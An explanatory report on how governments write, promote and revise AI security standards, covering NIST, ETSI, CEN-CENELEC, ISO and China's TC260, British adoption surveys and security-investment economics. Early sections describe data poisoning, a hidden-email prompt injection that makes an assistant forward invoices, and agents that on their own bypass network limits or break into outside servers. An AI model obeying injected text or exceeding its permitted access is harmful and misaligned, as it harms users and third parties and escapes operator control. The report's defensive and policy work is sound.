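# How governments promote AI security standards and use evidence from deployment to revise them

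## What are AI security standards, and why do governments want them used?

An AI security standard is a published, agreed document that sets out how to protect an AI system and its data from attack, theft and misuse, and how to limit the damage when the system fails. Some provisions apply to the developer, the company that builds a model or system, and others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it, which may be a hospital or a bank with no AI researchers of its own. Most of these standards are voluntary, though a legislature or a customer can make one binding. Governments work hard to get companies to follow them because an insecure AI system can hurt people who never chose to use it.

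### What can go wrong

An AI model gets its behaviour from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model's output fits the examples in the data. Attackers therefore have targets that older software lacked, such as the training data and the weights.

One way to attack an AI system is to corrupt its training data, which security specialists call data poisoning. Suppose a bank trains a fraud detector on past transactions, and a criminal adds a few hundred fraudulent ones labelled as legitimate. The detector will miss that kind of fraud, and an engineer who reads the program line by line will find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the weights.

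Prompt injection requires no access to a model's training. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it does not reliably tell the two apart. For example, a user might ask an AI office assistant to summarize the morning's email. One message contains a line in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to forward all invoices to an outside address. If the assistant can send email, it may forward them. The danger has grown with AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. To measure how easily attackers can hijack an agent in this way, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. They also built a program that generates increasingly effective attacks, and NIST (2026) reported that security benchmarks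 often overestimate how well models resist an attacker who adapts.

The weights are worth stealing because anyone who copies the file that contains them from a poorly secured server has a working version of a product that may have cost its developer a great deal of money. The thief can then train the safeguards out of the copy, and the developer cannot recall it.

The last type of failure can happen without an attacker. For example, a company tells an agent to probe a practice network for weaknesses, and the agent finds an open route to the internet and breaks into someone else's server because that helps it finish the task. NSA, the US signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, lists three general forms of this behaviour: bypassing network restrictions, moving sensitive data where it should not go, and exploiting vulnerabilities to gain unauthorised access.

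*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, calls such an event a "control incident" and defines it as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. (CISA helps defend American infrastructure against cyberattack.) "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so an agent that obeys an instruction an attacker hid in an email has not caused a control incident. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

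The distinction matters in practice because a filter that strips suspicious text from incoming email may stop a prompt injection but will do nothing about an agent that misbehaves without being attacked. It also affects whether AI security counts as part of cybersecurity. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for a European standard, describes AI security as a subset of cybersecurity. NIST, NSA and CISA point out that the two only partly overlap, because a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system, while a control incident originates in an AI system. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery it shouldn't may not have attacked any computer, so an organisation that treats AI security purely as a branch of cybersecurity could overlook such failures.

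### "Super intelligence" and the renamed American agencies

The title of that guidance uses the term superintelligence in a sense that can mislead readers who don't know its official meaning. The word ordinarily means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, as Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. In American government documents, it has meant AI of any kind, including spam filters, since President Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026) on 29 September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that "SI" keeps the existing legal definition of AI, that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. In early December, Giella found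 that some federal agencies still wrote "AI".

The centre within NIST that works on AI security has had three names in under two years. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. By 16 October 2026, the date of the key practices, it was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The second renaming seems to have changed little besides terminology. Tasks that the US Department of Commerce gave to CAISI, such as looking for backdoors in foreign systems, reappear in nearly the same words in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with "SI" in place of "AI". The main drawback is that American guidance on the subject now uses both terms, so readers who search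 for only one will miss part of it.

### Guideline, standard, contract, law

Limiting an agent's access to what its intended tasks require helps protect against both the hijacked agent and the straying one. An assistant that cannot send email cannot forward the invoices, no matter who told it to. Security engineers call this principle least privilege, and the key practices include it.

That document is a guideline, meaning official advice that no standards body has approved and that sets no testable requirement. The agencies call all ten of their practices voluntary. A standard goes through a more formal process. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) in December 2025, and national standards bodies approved it, according to Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems*. AI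 News reports that one provision, similar to the access rule, requires developers to restrict a system's functions so that attackers have less to aim at. Developers must meet this provision only if they want to claim that they meet the standard, and nobody has to make that claim. EVS lists no European directive or regulation behind the document.

A contract or a law can make a voluntary guideline binding. The first row of the table below paraphrases the American guideline, and the other three are invented examples of how the same rule would read as it became more binding.

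| Form | Wording | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Limit an agent's access to what its task needs. | Nobody | Nothing, directly |
| Standard | The developer shall limit an agent's access to what its documented task needs, and shall keep a record of each permission. | Whoever claims to meet the standard | The claim is false; an auditor can refuse a certificate |
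| Contract | The supplier shall meet the standard and shall show the buyer the record of permissions on request. | The supplier | The buyer can withhold payment, end the contract or sue |
| Law | No hospital may operate an agent that does not meet the standard. | Every hospital in the country | A regulator can fine the hospital or order it to switch the agent off |

The core of the rule hardly changes as it moves from advice to binding requirement, and the additions are mostly about proof. A guideline can leave "what its task needs" vague because no one will have to rule on it. Once money or a fine depends on the answer, somebody must write down what the task was and keep a list of permissions, and somebody else must check the list. This is a large part of why binding rules cost more than advice, and why wording that suits a guideline may work badly in law.

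At least the first of these steps, from official advice to a standard, does happen in practice. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the ETSI standard to earlier guidelines on secure AI development from the British and American cybersecurity agencies and to a British government code of practice. The standards body turned this advice into requirements.

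### Why governments take an interest

Companies have reason to secure their systems because thefts and breaches are expensive, but they do not bear the whole cost. If criminals steal a model's weights and use the model to break into power companies, the developer loses some sales, while the power companies and their customers lose much more. A developer that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on protecting the weights. The same applies to a deployer whose hijacked assistant leaks other people's records.

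The official American argument is similar but focuses on essential services. The AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy programme of July 2025, calls for planning to minimise the harm that AI system failures do to critical services and infrastructure (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). The plan tasks NIST with working with industry to include AI in standards and response frameworks.

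Commerce is at least as strong a motive as security. CAISI's list of aims, in the March 2026 briefing from NIST, begins with the spread of AI through the American economy and ends with secure deployment and protection from adversaries. The two goals are compatible, since a hospital that fears a breach will put off buying AI. But CAISI also has instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and to help ensure American dominance of international standards.

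Much of the American preference for voluntary standards comes from a reluctance to regulate AI. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with overly burdensome regulation. A government that holds this view but still worries about the theft of model weights has few options besides voluntary standards and its own purchasing. This preference is political and is not evidence that voluntary standards work.

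### From writing to revision, and back

A standard works only if it goes through a cycle of writing, adoption, testing and revision. Organisations adopt the standard and test it by using it, and its writers then revise it based on reports of what went wrong. Governments can act at every stage of this cycle.

Governments can speed up the writing of standards by preparing first drafts for the committees. In NIST's pilot project for "zero drafts", staff prepare a text with public comment and then give it to the standards organisations. As of March 2026, NIST had published outlines for two drafts, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting models and datasets. It also asked the public how to secure AI agents and received about 400 submissions.

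Governments have the most tools for promoting adoption, which means that an organisation puts the practices into effect rather than only endorsing them. They can buy only from suppliers that meet a standard, offer legal protection to companies that follow it, or write it into law. CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, is a modest step of the first kind. NIST describes it as support for evaluating AI systems during federal procurement.

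Testing in use is less developed. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a literature review to report on monitoring AI systems after deployment, and found repeated calls for guidance on basic methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. A government can fund such studies or run them on the systems it uses. Without them, a standards body knows how many organisations adopted its standard but has little idea whether it prevented any incidents.

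NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes two forms of reporting. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. A government can set up channels for either, and it can make incident reporting compulsory. The key practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly, both voluntarily.

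The last step is slow. In a recent American example, NIST brought together more than 400 people on 14 May 2026 to discuss how organisations handle AI incidents. It announced the resulting report on 2 November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), and named an update of SP 800-61, its general guidelines on incident response, as future work. Nearly six months had passed between the discussion and the report, and the guidelines had still not been revised. In that time, the Chinese company Z.ai released one model in June and its successor in August. The report is also based on participants' accounts of their practices and gaps, which are useful but don't provide a count of failures in deployed systems.

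AI changes too much for its security standards to last for decades, as a standard for an electrical plug can. Robert Saul, who manages incident response for customers of Amazon's cloud business, argued in the abstract of a talk published by NIST (2026) that organisations deploy AI faster than they update their incident plans, and that every phase of the usual plan needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent. Saul's employer sells services in this area and the abstract offers no figures, but others have reached a similar view. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, finds that existing frameworks deal poorly with systems whose reasoning nobody can observe. An organisation that cannot tell how far a failure has spread may have to shut down much more than it needs to.

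There are also reasons not to revise a standard constantly. Each new edition costs its users money, and a company that has just paid an auditor to check it against one version will not welcome another a few months later. Some parts of a standard also stay current longer than others. NIST, NSA and CISA tie their advice on access to an existing control in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, and the principle of least privilege is much older than AI agents. The details beneath that principle go out of date quickly, such as which tools an agent can reach, which attacks a test should include, and how closely a person needs to watch. A standard that keeps these details in a separate annex can change them without reopening the rest.

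## Who writes AI security standards, and how do the bodies differ?

How quickly the details of a standard can change depends on who has to approve the changes. NIST can publish a revision once its staff have reviewed public comments. An international standard needs the votes of dozens of countries. In China, the government supervises the committee that writes a standard and later applies that standard.

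Outside the United States, four bodies matter most. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are worldwide federations of national standards bodies, and they share an AI committee called SC 42. According to ETSI (2026), the European Union officially recognises only three standards organisations. They are ETSI, CEN and CENELEC, and the last two run a joint AI committee called JTC 21. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, works under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

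| Body | Who drafts | Who votes | Legal force | Free to read? | Time to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Its staff, often with outside co-authors | Nobody; NIST decides after public comment | None on companies; US agencies must follow some texts | Yes | 18 months for the AI Risk Management Framework, from the first request for comments |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Experts whom national standards bodies nominate | National bodies, one vote each | None until a law or contract cites the text | Mostly no | About three years |
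| ETSI | Experts from member companies, governments and universities | National standards bodies for a European standard; ETSI's own committee for a specification | None, unless the EU cites the text as a harmonised standard | Yes | Eight months for its AI security standard, starting from a finished specification |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts whom national standards bodies nominate | National bodies, with more weight for larger countries | Once the EU cites a text, whoever follows it is presumed to meet the law | Mostly no | Still at work on the AI Act standards in May 2026, three years after the EU's request |
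| TC260 | Companies, research institutes and state bodies | Committee members; the state standards authority then approves | Mandatory or voluntary, depending on the type of standard | Mostly yes | 14 months to turn its 2024 requirements for generative AI into a national standard |

### Votes, membership and price

Voting is slow because each national body has to consult companies and ministries at home first. But a country that has voted for a standard has less excuse to write a rival one. The European system is stricter, since every national body in it has to adopt each new European standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Foreign standards bodies have no obligation to act on a NIST guideline.

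ETSI is unusual because companies, universities and government departments can join it directly, without going through a national delegation. It has over 900 members from more than 60 countries. A British ministry could therefore take its own text to an ETSI committee and work on it there, even after the UK had left the EU. The same openness has made the EU cautious. Under a 2022 amendment to the EU's law on standards, only national bodies can make the main decisions on standards that the European Commission orders. The Commission ordered standards for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, from CEN and CENELEC rather than ETSI.

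ISO, IEC and the national bodies earn part of their income by selling standards. Taxpayers fund NIST, and members' fees largely fund ETSI, so both can publish their texts for free. An ISO standard costs far less than an audit, but the price still puts off people who only want to find out whether it applies to them. Copyright also limits how much of a paid text a regulator or trade association can reprint in free guidance.

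The label "voluntary" means less in China than elsewhere. TC260's requirements for generative AI services became a national standard, GB/T 45654, in April 2025, and the "T" marks it as voluntary. But a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to file it with the regulator, along with a security assessment based on those requirements. The requirements also cover different topics from the Western texts. Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and the 2024 version's list of 31 risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values". Protecting model weights from theft, a central topic in American documents, gets much less attention.

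### The main documents in late 2026

The AI Risk Management Framework is NIST's general guide to the harms AI can do, and many organisations treat it as the "lodestar" for AI governance, according to Pillsbury (2026), an American law firm. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and treats security as one of several properties of a trustworthy system. It contains little guidance on how to protect a file of model weights. NIST adds detail through "profiles", which apply a framework to one field. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a profile for generative AI, from July 2024, and an April 2026 concept note for another on critical infrastructure.

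The Cyber AI Profile builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of results that a security programme should achieve, such as knowing which systems the organisation has and being able to restore them after an attack. The profile applies those results to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attackers who use AI. It may be the most widely useful of the NIST texts because so many companies already organise their security around the framework. It attracted more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026).

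The control overlays are meant to be more concrete. NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), covers measures from passwords to locked doors. An overlay selects the controls that matter for one kind of system and adapts them. For example, a general rule about limiting access to sensitive files might become a rule about who may copy model weights. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* describes planned overlays for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

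NIST started with predictive AI, the older kind of system that scores loans or flags fraud, despite widespread concern about agents. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, explained in GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) that everyone is still deploying predictive systems, and that the standards community has barely worked out how to measure and evaluate even those.

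Anyone writing requirements also needs agreed names for the attacks. The draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Hamin wrote it with co-authors from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. It concentrates on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST intends other standards to use its terms, though the draft itself contains no requirements.

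The AI Agent Standards Initiative is a programme of work rather than a document for companies to follow. NIST launched it early in 2026 to convene experts, look for gaps and write voluntary guidelines, which industry bodies can then turn into standards. One strand deals with how a computer system can identify which agent is making a request, on whose behalf, and with what permissions. In a March briefing, NIST listed forthcoming guidelines on agent security and on preventing distillation, the training of a rival model on another model's outputs.

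In Europe, ETSI's AI security standard applies to AI systems in general, and no EU law refers to it. JTC 21 is drafting a separate cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, to spell out what the AI Act requires of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If the Commission cites prEN 18282, following it will count as evidence of complying with the Act. ETSI describes its standard as "positioned to support" the Act's cybersecurity provisions and has published a document that matches the standard's requirements to the Act, but neither the description nor the document has the legal effect of a citation.

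Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published its voluntary *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024. Much like the ETSI standard, they cover a system's planning, development, deployment, operation and disposal. A companion guide collects practical measures. In October 2025, the agency released a draft addendum on securing AI agents for comment, some months before NIST asked the public what security advice for agents should contain.

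SC 42's most prominent standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Auditors can certify companies against it, which they cannot do with the NIST framework, but security is only a small part of what they check.

| Document | Issuer | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Version 1.0 since January 2023; revision under way |
| Cyber AI Profile, now Cyber SI Profile | NIST | Preliminary draft, December 2025; NIST is reviewing comments |
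| Control overlays | NIST | Concept paper and one annotated outline; no public draft as of 20 October 2026 |
| Adversarial Machine Learning | NIST | Draft of 9 November 2026; comments due 18 December |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST | Programme running since early 2026 |
| EN 304 223, baseline AI security requirements | ETSI | Adopted December 2025 |
| prEN 18282, AI cybersecurity for the AI Act | CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | In preparation as of May 2026 |
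| Guidelines on Securing AI Systems | Singapore | Published October 2024; addendum on agents drafted in 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | ISO/IEC SC 42 | Published December 2023 |
| GB/T 45654, generative AI services | TC260 | In effect since November 2025 |

### From a British code to a European standard

The ETSI standard builds on guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA published with agencies from other countries in November 2023. In May 2024 the British technology ministry put a draft code of practice with 12 principles out for comment. The final AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published on 31 January 2025, had 13 because the ministry had added one on disposing of data and models at the end of a system's life. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that the guidelines and the code drew feedback from hundreds of organisations and government departments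 in more than 20 countries. The ministry had planned from the start to take the code to ETSI.

The first conversion took two and a half months, and ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a 15-page technical specification, was ready on 15 April 2025. ETSI kept the 13 principles and sorted them into five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* puts the number of "trackable" principles beneath them at 72, and an organisation can check these off one at a time. ETSI also published an implementation guide with worked examples, including a hospital chatbot that books appointments and a law firm that feeds confidential casework to an openly available model.

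If anybody had enforced the specification, its references would have caused trouble. ETSI separates "normative" references, which a user needs in order to apply the text, from "informative" ones, which are only helpful. The specification had 21 normative references, including a superseded draft of NIST's risk framework, a beta version of OpenAI's internal safety policy, and a software toolkit from the chip company Nvidia. Some had no date, and under ETSI's rules an undated reference means the latest version. Read literally, the specification made any company that claimed to meet it rely on websites that other people could edit.

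ETSI corrected this in the second conversion, from specification to European standard. The draft it circulated in September 2025, under the same title, has no normative references. All 21 had moved to the informative list, whose heading now states that conformance does not require them. The new list also includes a companion document that explains how to assess whether a system conforms to the provisions. An auditor needs both changes because it is hard to certify anyone against requirements that keep changing.

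The substance changed less. The principles kept their titles and order, and the definitions stayed the same. National standards bodies from more than 30 countries took part in a combined public enquiry and vote. Slovenia's standards body gives 30 November as the end of the enquiry, and ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December, which left little time to consider objections. ETSI calls the procedure rigorous and may have settled most disagreements earlier, but the dates suggest the national bodies largely endorsed a text others had already written.

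The British code became a European standard in just over ten months, or about 19 months counting from the May 2024 draft. The standard was still voluntary for companies, but standards bodies in ETSI's system had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard by 30 September 2026.

The ETSI standard also cites an outdated source on attacks. It refers to the 2023 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, although NIST had issued a newer edition earlier in 2025. NIST has since drafted another edition, which focuses on agents.

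### NIST's influence without enforcement

NIST cannot inspect a company, fine it or order it to change anything. Its publications gain force when others cite them. Federal rules require American agencies to apply controls from the NIST catalogue to their own systems, and defence contracts require suppliers to follow a related NIST publication when they handle sensitive information. Texas's 2025 AI law offers a legal defence to companies that substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile. According to Pillsbury, bank supervisors and purchasing departments also adopt NIST's frameworks informally as their idea of good practice. Crowell, in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, told clients that the draft Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs.

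The best argument for this arrangement is that companies will show a non-regulator things they would hide from an agency that could fine them. NIST's March briefing describes agreements that give its AI centre privileged access to models before and after release. Developers waive their terms of service so that government staff can try to break the safeguards, and the two sides share the results in confidence. More than 290 organisations also work with the centre through a research consortium. Access to the models gives NIST's writers first-hand knowledge of how frontier models fail, which a committee of national delegates would struggle to get.

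Anyone can also copy a NIST text into a contract, a state law or another country's guidance without paying or asking permission, which is probably one reason so many people have. ETSI has matched its standard to NIST's Cyber AI Profile even though the profile is still a draft.

Supporters also credit the model with speed, but the record is mixed. NIST aimed to issue the first overlay for public comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. Fourteen months after the concept paper, with that fiscal year over, the project had produced an annotated outline for one of its five overlays. ETSI took less time to put the British code through two conversions and a vote. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NIST, because ETSI started from a finished text of a few pages, while NIST is adapting a catalogue with hundreds of controls. NIST can move faster when a text is short and needs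 no new consensus, but its most detailed AI security work has not been quick, even without a vote.

The usual complaint about these texts is that their wording is too general. NIST tells organisations that they can use "as many – or as few" suggestions from the overlays and the risk framework's playbook as suit them. Both a bank and a two-person company can therefore use the texts, but a buyer learns very little from a supplier's claim to "follow NIST", and lawyers doubt that a court could apply such language. The overlays should help if NIST releases them.

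Dependence on one government is the more serious weakness, because tighter drafting cannot fix it. The AI Action Plan names NIST in more than 25 of its 90-odd recommended actions, so the White House sets much of the agency's agenda. One of these actions, according to NIST's page for the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), is to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these topics is about security, and the edits may leave the security content untouched. But an elected administration with a political programme ordered them, and a later one could order them reversed.

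The AI centre's name changes were political in the same way. The Biden administration created the centre, as CIO Dive notes, and the Trump administration chose both later names. The overlays project changed its name three weeks after the "super intelligence" order. Funding is another risk, since Congress sets NIST's budget every year, and in May 2025 the White House proposed cutting that budget by $325 million.

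Politics also affects other standards bodies. The Commission decides what to order from JTC 21, and TC260 answers to a regulator. But a government that wants to delete a passage from an ISO or ETSI standard has to persuade other countries to vote for the change, whereas the US government can order NIST to make it. Where a state law refers to the latest version of a NIST text, as the Texas law does, such a revision can change what a company may rely on in court without a vote in Congress or the state legislature.

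## How widely are voluntary security standards used, and why not more?

No published survey appears to measure how many organisations follow any particular AI security standard. The closest substitute is a British survey from late 2025, in which 24% of businesses using or considering AI had at least some security practices for it.

### Practices, awareness and certificates

That figure comes from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by DSIT, the British technology ministry, which wrote the code of practice behind the ETSI standard. The polling firm Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities, mostly by telephone, and weighted the answers to represent the country. It put the security question only to the 31% of businesses that had adopted AI, were adopting it or were actively considering it. The 24% of that group who answered yes amount to about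 7% of all businesses.

Some businesses in the group had not yet started using AI, so they had little to secure. But 21% of all businesses had adopted AI tools, and even if every business that reported having security practices was one of these adopters, only about 35% of adopters would have had such practices.

The question was also easy to say yes to. According to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*, interviewers asked about "specific cyber security practices or processes in place to manage the risks" of using AI. A company that tells staff not to paste customer records into a chatbot could truthfully say yes, and so could one that meets every provision of the ETSI standard. DSIT describes another 38% of the group as planning to introduce such practices within 12 months, but the answer those businesses chose was that they "may implement these".

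Businesses that say they have AI security practices may be counting general measures such as firewalls. For DSIT's earlier *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), another research firm interviewed 350 businesses that used AI or planned to. Among the 239 current users, 40% said they had security practices specifically for AI. When businesses that had or intended to have such practices were asked to describe them, 27% mentioned firewalls and 29% did not know. A firewall blocks unwanted network traffic, so it does little against prompt injection.

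The adoption figures from the two surveys, 40% in the earlier one and 24% in the later one, can't be compared directly, so they don't show that adoption fell. The earlier survey covered only selected sectors, overrepresented medium and large companies, and did not use weighting to correct for this. Its 40% also leaves out businesses that were still considering AI.

Most companies that sell AI security have heard of the British code. In DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), 92% of 50 such providers had heard of the code and 86% had heard of the ETSI standard. When asked which guidelines they refer to in creating or selling their services, only about half named either document unprompted. About one in seven brought the documents up with clients. These providers are probably the country's best-informed companies on this subject, and their customers may know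 much less. The breaches survey included questions for businesses about two other government codes but not the AI one.

Cyber Essentials, an older British scheme, shows how widely rates of awareness, practice and certification can differ. The government-backed certificate covers five basic kinds of protection, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The figures below are from the breaches survey.

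| Cyber Essentials, late 2025 | All businesses | Large businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of the scheme | 17% | 64% |
| Reported controls in all five areas | 24% | 70% |
| Held the basic certificate | 5% | 35% |

More businesses had the controls than had heard of the scheme that recommends them, so a count of certificates would understate how many organisations roughly follow a standard. It would also miss any that picked up the practice from an IT supplier. Businesses that know about official advice often don't act on it. Of those that recognised at least one government campaign or piece of guidance, 38% said they had changed something as a result and 46% said they had done nothing.

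DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) found that the share of medium and large businesses reporting adherence to Cyber Essentials rose from 23% to 30% in a year. The survey returns to many of the same organisations, and those that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely to have improved across all five controls by their next interview. Organisations that had only minor incidents showed no clear change. Many firms seem to improve their security after a harmful incident, which is a poor way to prevent the first serious failure of an AI system.

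IBM's 2026 study of data breaches found that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI, according to FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge*. The figure covers only organisations that had a breach, so it is not an adoption rate. It also doesn't show how much the controls help, since organisations without a breach may lack them just as often.

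### The Cybersecurity Framework after eight years

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, published in February 2014, is the longest test of the voluntary approach. Federal agencies have promoted it to companies since its release. The US government divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, such as water, energy and banking, and gives each a lead agency. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, repeatedly asked those agencies to find out how many organisations in their sectors used the framework and whether it had improved security.

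GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that most of the nine lead agencies could not say how widely their sectors used NIST's cybersecurity framework. Two had a method for measuring adoption, and two more had begun developing one. Yet 13 of the 16 sectors had taken steps to encourage use of the framework, according to HSToday. All 12 organisations GAO interviewed used it at least in part, but such a small, selected group cannot represent all 16 sectors.

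GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022) reported that agencies had determined the extent of adoption in three sectors, had taken first steps to do so in four, and had taken no steps in the other nine.

Evidence of improvement was even scarcer. The lead agencies for 11 sectors could not describe any improvement. The best figure came from the Environmental Protection Agency, which found that 146 water utilities had increased their use of the recommended controls by about 32%. All 146 had asked for a technical assessment, so they were probably keener on security than the average utility. The agency also counted controls rather than breaches. The other reported improvement was in government facilities, where officials credited the framework with better performance measures and more standardised information. But federal agencies have had to use the framework since 2017, so their experience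 is weak evidence about voluntary adoption.

The agencies told GAO that they had trouble because the framework is voluntary, organisations lacked the knowledge and skills to apply it, other priorities came first, and improvement is hard to measure precisely. An agency that cannot require a company to adopt a framework usually cannot require it to fill in a questionnaire about it either. The framework also has no pass mark, so it is unclear what an agency should count as adoption.

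The Department of Defense was in a better position because its sector consists largely of its own suppliers. GAO recorded that the department had a monitoring process by November 2019. A January 2025 update on agriculture still described efforts to build relationships with the sector.

After eight years of promotion, the US government could not say how widely most sectors used its best-known security framework. That doesn't prove the framework failed, since it may have prevented many breaches that nobody counted. But it will be just as hard to tell how widely the AI standards modelled on it are used unless someone plans in advance how to measure this.

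### Why firms hold back

According to HSToday, companies gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) four reasons for not adopting the framework: too few resources, too little knowledge, existing regulations and more pressing priorities. CAISI has since held sessions on barriers to adoption. Economists would add that even a well-informed company with money to spend may decline, because part of the benefit goes to other people.

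British businesses have little experience of expensive breaches. When DSIT asked what their most disruptive breach of the past year had cost them, the median answer was £0, and 95% put the cost at £4,000 or less. Most of these incidents were fraudulent emails. A survey of this size will miss most of the rare, very expensive breaches, and it covers only the company's own costs, not losses to customers or other outsiders.

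Buyers also struggle to judge the security of what they buy. A hospital comparing two AI assistants can see the price and try out the answers, but it cannot see how well each developer protects its model weights or how thoroughly it tested for prompt injection. A developer that spends more on security must charge more for a product that looks the same, so competition can weaken security. In the breaches survey, 38% of businesses said security was not a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies. That is a reasonable shortcut for a shop with five employees, but it gives established companies little reason to improve. Even buyers who notice a weakness may go ahead. One medium-sized firm told Ipsos that it had adopted a customer database without multi-factor authentication even though an employee had raised the problem.

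A company's security also depends on other firms. A bank can restrict its AI agent carefully and still lose data through a supplier's plug-in. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* lists compromised plug-ins, applications and software interfaces among the most common causes of breaches that targeted AI, at 27%. Firms have less reason to spend on security when another firm's neglect can still harm them. They can also be tempted to rely on each other. Lentso (2025), in a student thesis, modelled two connected firms and found that they tended to spend too little when each firm's protection added to the other's, because each could benefit from the other's effort. This result comes from a model rather than measurements, but British businesses do give the risk from other firms little attention, and only 15% had reviewed the security of their immediate suppliers.

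Small firms face a further problem because many costs of following a standard hardly depend on company size. A company with ten employees, like one with ten thousand, has to read the standard, work out which parts apply, keep records and perhaps pay an auditor. The AI security providers in DSIT's market study said that 37% of their services cost £50,000 a year or more per customer and 35% were free. DSIT concluded from the range of prices that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for small organisations. That seems optimistic, because the researchers asked sellers rather than customers, a free service may do much less than an expensive one, and none of these prices includes the customer's own staff time. The sellers mostly blamed weak interest on clients who gave security a low priority or underestimated the danger.

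### How much would a rational firm spend?

Even a firm that paid for all the damage from a breach would leave some risk in place, because beyond some point extra protection costs more than it saves. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out the standard model of this decision. In the model, a breach has probability v and would cause a loss L, so the expected loss is v × L. Spending z on security lowers the probability to S(z). The firm's net gain is (v − S(z)) × L − z, so it should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar.

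Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of S, the best amount never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. (The constant e is about 2.718.) The reason is easiest to see if each extra dollar removes the same small fraction, k, of whatever risk remains:

- The probability of a breach after spending z is S(z) = v × e^(−kz).
- The best amount to spend is z = ln(kvL) / k.
- As a share of the expected loss, that is ln(x) / x, where x = kvL.

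x is the number of dollars that the first dollar of spending saves. If x is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing. As x increases above 1, the share rises to a maximum of 1/e (about 37%) when x is about 2.72, then falls because very effective protection doesn't take much money. So 37% is a ceiling, and a firm that treated it as a recommended budget would usually overspend.

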